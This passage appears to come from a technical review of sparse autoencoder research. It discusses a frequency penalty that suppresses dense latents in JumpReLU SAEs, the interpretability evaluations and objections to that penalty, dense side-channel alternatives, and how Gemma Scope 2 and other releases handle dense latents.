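where $f_0$ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal. For latents much rarer than $f_0$, the first term dominates and the penalty is almost the same as before. For much denser latents, the second term dominates. With $f_0 = 0.1$, the ten equally frequent latents have a penalty of $0.75\lambda$, and the uneven group has one of $2.19\lambda$.

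The team also considered using the squared term alone, which would avoid the extra setting $f_0$. For a fixed average frequency, this amounts to minimising the variance of the frequencies. But it penalises rare latents too lightly, so the SAE would have few very rare latents as well as few dense ones.

JumpReLU SAEs suit this approach because training already estimates how each threshold affects the number of active latents, and a latent's frequency is its average contribution to that number over a batch. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent with a true density of 10% fires about 410 times, so the estimate of its frequency is typically off by only half a percentage point.

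To test the penalty, the team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data. They tried two values of $f_0$, meant to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, and compared these SAEs with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty removed most of the dense latents and had no noticeable effect on the rest of the density histogram, particularly at one of the two settings. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. This weakens the suggestion that JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs depends on its dense latents, since most of the advantage remained without them.

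### Did the latents become more interpretable?

The team scored each latent by how well a language model could estimate its activations from a written explanation, measured as a rank correlation.

When all latents were weighted equally, the average scores showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better and the JumpReLU variants slightly worse. But dense latents barely affect this average. As an extreme case, the team describes an SAE in which a small set of latents reconstructs the whole activation while each of the others detects one specific pair of words. Its average score would be excellent, even though the latents that reconstruct the activation could be meaningless.

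When the team weighted each latent's score by its frequency, SAEs with the frequency penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Nearly all SAEs scored worse as L0 increased, but those with the frequency penalty started to improve again beyond a certain L0. The team could not explain this improvement.

Denser latents generally scored lower at every L0, but some of the more frequent latents that remained under the penalty were interpretable, so frequency is an imprecise guide to which latents are worth removing.

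### Where does the signal go?

The penalty can lower a latent's density by raising its threshold. In these experiments, the penalty trained only the thresholds, so this is its direct effect. In the earlier illustration, take a signal with $\sigma = 2$ and an L0 coefficient of $\lambda = 1$. The best threshold then satisfies

$$\theta^2 = \lambda \left( 1 + \frac{2f}{f_0} \right),$$

where $f$ is the resulting density of each latent. Solving this for two example values of $f_0$ gives:

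| Penalty | Threshold | Density of each latent | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 only | 0.5σ | 31% | 3% |
| With $f_0 = 0.1$ | 1.01σ | 16% | 21% |
| With $f_0 = 0.01$ | 1.65σ | 5% | 56% |

If the penalty changed only the thresholds, it would make the dense latents less dense by moving much of their signal into the error. The overall error might still rise only slightly, because the dense latents would use less of the L0 budget and other latents could use the freed part to explain something else.

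The encoder and decoder also adapt during training, so an SAE can instead divide a dense latent into several rarer ones. Suppose it replaces a latent that fires on 40% of tokens with four that share its decoder vector, each firing on a different quarter of those tokens. The reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but with $f_0 = 0.1$ the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $0.8\lambda$. The team gives this as a reason for doubt, since the new latents might be just as hard to interpret as the old one, and adds that the same thing could be happening in Gated SAEs.

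Frequency-weighted scores offer some evidence about whether dense latents are merely split into equally uninterpretable ones. If four latents with the same low score replace one dense latent, their combined weight equals its weight and the average stays the same. An improved average therefore suggests that such splitting doesn't fully explain the change. But the average also improves if the SAE drops the dense signal and uses the freed budget for interpretable sparse latents, so an SAE can score better while omitting more of what the language model represents.

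The team did not extensively evaluate the penalised SAEs on tasks such as probing or steering. In the same set of research notes, Smith and colleagues describe training linear probes to detect harmful requests. Probes that read a Gemma Scope SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar kinds of prompts than probes that read the residual stream. Running this comparison on SAEs with and without the frequency penalty would show whether the penalty discards information that matters for the task.

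### Is there a principled reason to penalise frequency?

A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that the penalty may split up the axes of a real dense subspace. This fits the finding in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that the dense subspace recurs across random seeds but its individual latents don't, as we would expect if the axes were interchangeable.

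The commenter also objected that the penalty is ad hoc. Ordinary sparsity penalties relate to description length, the amount of information needed to specify each activation. The commenter doubted that description length is the right target for understanding models, but thought it at least coherent. They saw no comparable reason to care about the spread of frequencies.

A short calculation suggests that description length favours dense latents in the number of bits per firing. With an efficient code, recording whether a latent fired takes 1 bit per token if its density is 50%, and about 0.03 bits if its density is 0.3%. Per firing, that is 2 bits for the dense latent and about 10 for the rare one. Recording the strength of an activation takes extra bits in both cases. By this standard, each firing of a dense latent should be penalised less than a firing of a rare one, but the frequency penalty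 penalises it more.

The team had already listed the possibility of meaningful dense latents among its own doubts, and agreed that the penalty may target the wrong thing. It had released the idea for others to build on, and said it would have checked the method further if it were continuing with SAE research. On the second objection, one person replied that ad hoc training methods are different from ad hoc definitions, and that machine learning has often made progress with ad hoc methods, provided that the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed, but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

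That disagreement is hard to settle with the published results, because the evidence for the penalty consists mainly of those scores. The ablation experiment by Sun and colleagues strengthens the objection, since it indicates that dense latents reflect structure in the activations, but it doesn't show that every dense latent is worth keeping. The team suggested that some may be pathological and others legitimate. If so, a penalty on frequency alone can't separate them.

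### A separate channel for dense structure

Instead of suppressing dense latents, an SAE could represent dense information by other means. Engels and colleagues suggest low-rank dense side channels, because a linear map can predict much of the SAE error. One way to build such a channel is to add a linear term to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + U V^{\top} \mathbf{x},$$

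where $U$ and $V$ each have $r$ columns. The added term copies information along at most $r$ directions on every token, without any thresholds. In the earlier illustration, a channel with $r = 1$ would reproduce the signal exactly at any L0, and neither latent of the opposite pair would be necessary. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, where about 100 dense latents contribute more than 10 active latents per token, a channel with $r = 50$ might free that part of the budget if those latents all form opposite pairs.

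The rank $r$ has to stay small, because with $r = d$ the channel could copy the entire activation and the SAE would reconstruct everything without using any latents. A fair comparison would have to account for the rank as well as L0.

A low-rank channel can't capture the dense component as Engels and colleagues define it, because that component spans more than a few directions. It could capture the signals that dense latents now encode, along with the parts of those signals that fall below the thresholds. Researchers would still have to work out what the channel's $r$ directions mean, but they could analyse them as one subspace, which may suit dense latents better than explaining each latent separately.

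The other proposal is to combine sparse and dense coding. Engels and colleagues point to work by Tasissa and colleagues on learning dictionaries for data that is the sum of a sparse part and a dense part. The dense part needs some structure of its own. Suppose a model of the activation adds an unrestricted vector $\mathbf{u}$ to the SAE's reconstruction and penalises its squared length with a coefficient $\mu$. For an SAE error $\mathbf{e}$, the best choice is

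$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{e}}{1 + \mu},$$

which is just a smaller copy of the error. The total error would fall, but nobody would have learned anything about what the error contains.

Engels and colleagues leave both proposals to future work. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on language models in *Gemma Scope 2*. They trained transcoders, a related architecture, with and without an affine skip connection, a linear map from the transcoder's input directly to its output. The map can be full-rank because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output rather than reproducing its own input, so copying the input isn't a solution.

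The skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0. In an analysis of one prompt, they also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on a prediction. Some of what transcoder latents represent is therefore linear and doesn't need sparse latents. The tests don't show whether the skip connections replaced dense latents in particular.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) applies a low-rank correction to the language model instead. It keeps a trained SAE fixed and fine-tunes the model around it with small low-rank changes to the model's weights. On Gemma Scope SAEs, this removed 30% to 55% of the increase in cross-entropy loss from inserting the SAE. The method trains the model to work without what the SAE misses, but doesn't reveal what that is. Because the fine-tuning changes the model, an explanation based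 on the SAE then applies to a slightly different model.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, like *AbsTopK*, allows negative activations, so one latent can replace a pair with opposite directions. For the signal in the illustration, a signed latent with a threshold of 0.5σ would fire on 62% of tokens, while each latent in the pair fires on 31%. The number of dense latents would halve, but L0 and the unexplained variance would stay the same. The number of dense latents is therefore a poor measure of how much dense information an SAE captures.

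### What recent SAE releases do

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. The collection uses the frequency penalty despite the doubts the penalty's inventors had expressed, and it covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all models in the collection use JumpReLU with a quadratic L0 penalty, a frequency penalty and a version of the Matryoshka loss.

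The quadratic L0 penalty pulls the number of active latents towards a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda \, \frac{2}{L_0^\star} \big( \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_0 - L_0^\star \big)^2 .$$

Like the standard penalty, it depends only on how many latents fire, so it doesn't discourage dense latents by itself. The frequency penalty is a secondary term that discourages them. In the original experiments, the frequency-based penalty was the only sparsity penalty.

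McDougall and colleagues measured densities on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With an aggressive version of the frequency penalty, no residual-stream latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. They again found that frequent latents were slightly less interpretable than rare ones.

Users of Gemma Scope 2 can't conclude from this that Gemma 3 has no dense features. If the model tracks position or regulates its confidence along fixed directions, as Gemma 2 2B seems to, that information must be in rarer latents, in the decoder bias or in the SAE error. The bias is the same for every token, so it can hold only the average. Comparing these SAEs with otherwise identical ones trained without the frequency penalty would show how much of the remaining information goes into the error.

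The frequency penalty also works against one purpose of the Matryoshka loss. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which released SAEs for several Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, recommends the design for finding general concepts that occur very often, such as parts of speech. By discouraging absorption, the loss encourages a general latent to fire wherever its concept is present. But nouns make up well over 10% of English text, so a latent that fired on every noun would exceed the limit in Gemma Scope 2. An SAE with that limit has to split nouns among several latents or leave some nouns out.

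Not every recent release suppresses dense latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on the Qwen3-Instruct models with JumpReLU and a standard L0 penalty, following the first Gemma Scope. These SAEs are likely to have dense latents, as the first Gemma Scope SAEs did. If a study finds more dense latents in Qwen3 than in Gemma 3, the difference may be due more to the training penalties than to the language models.
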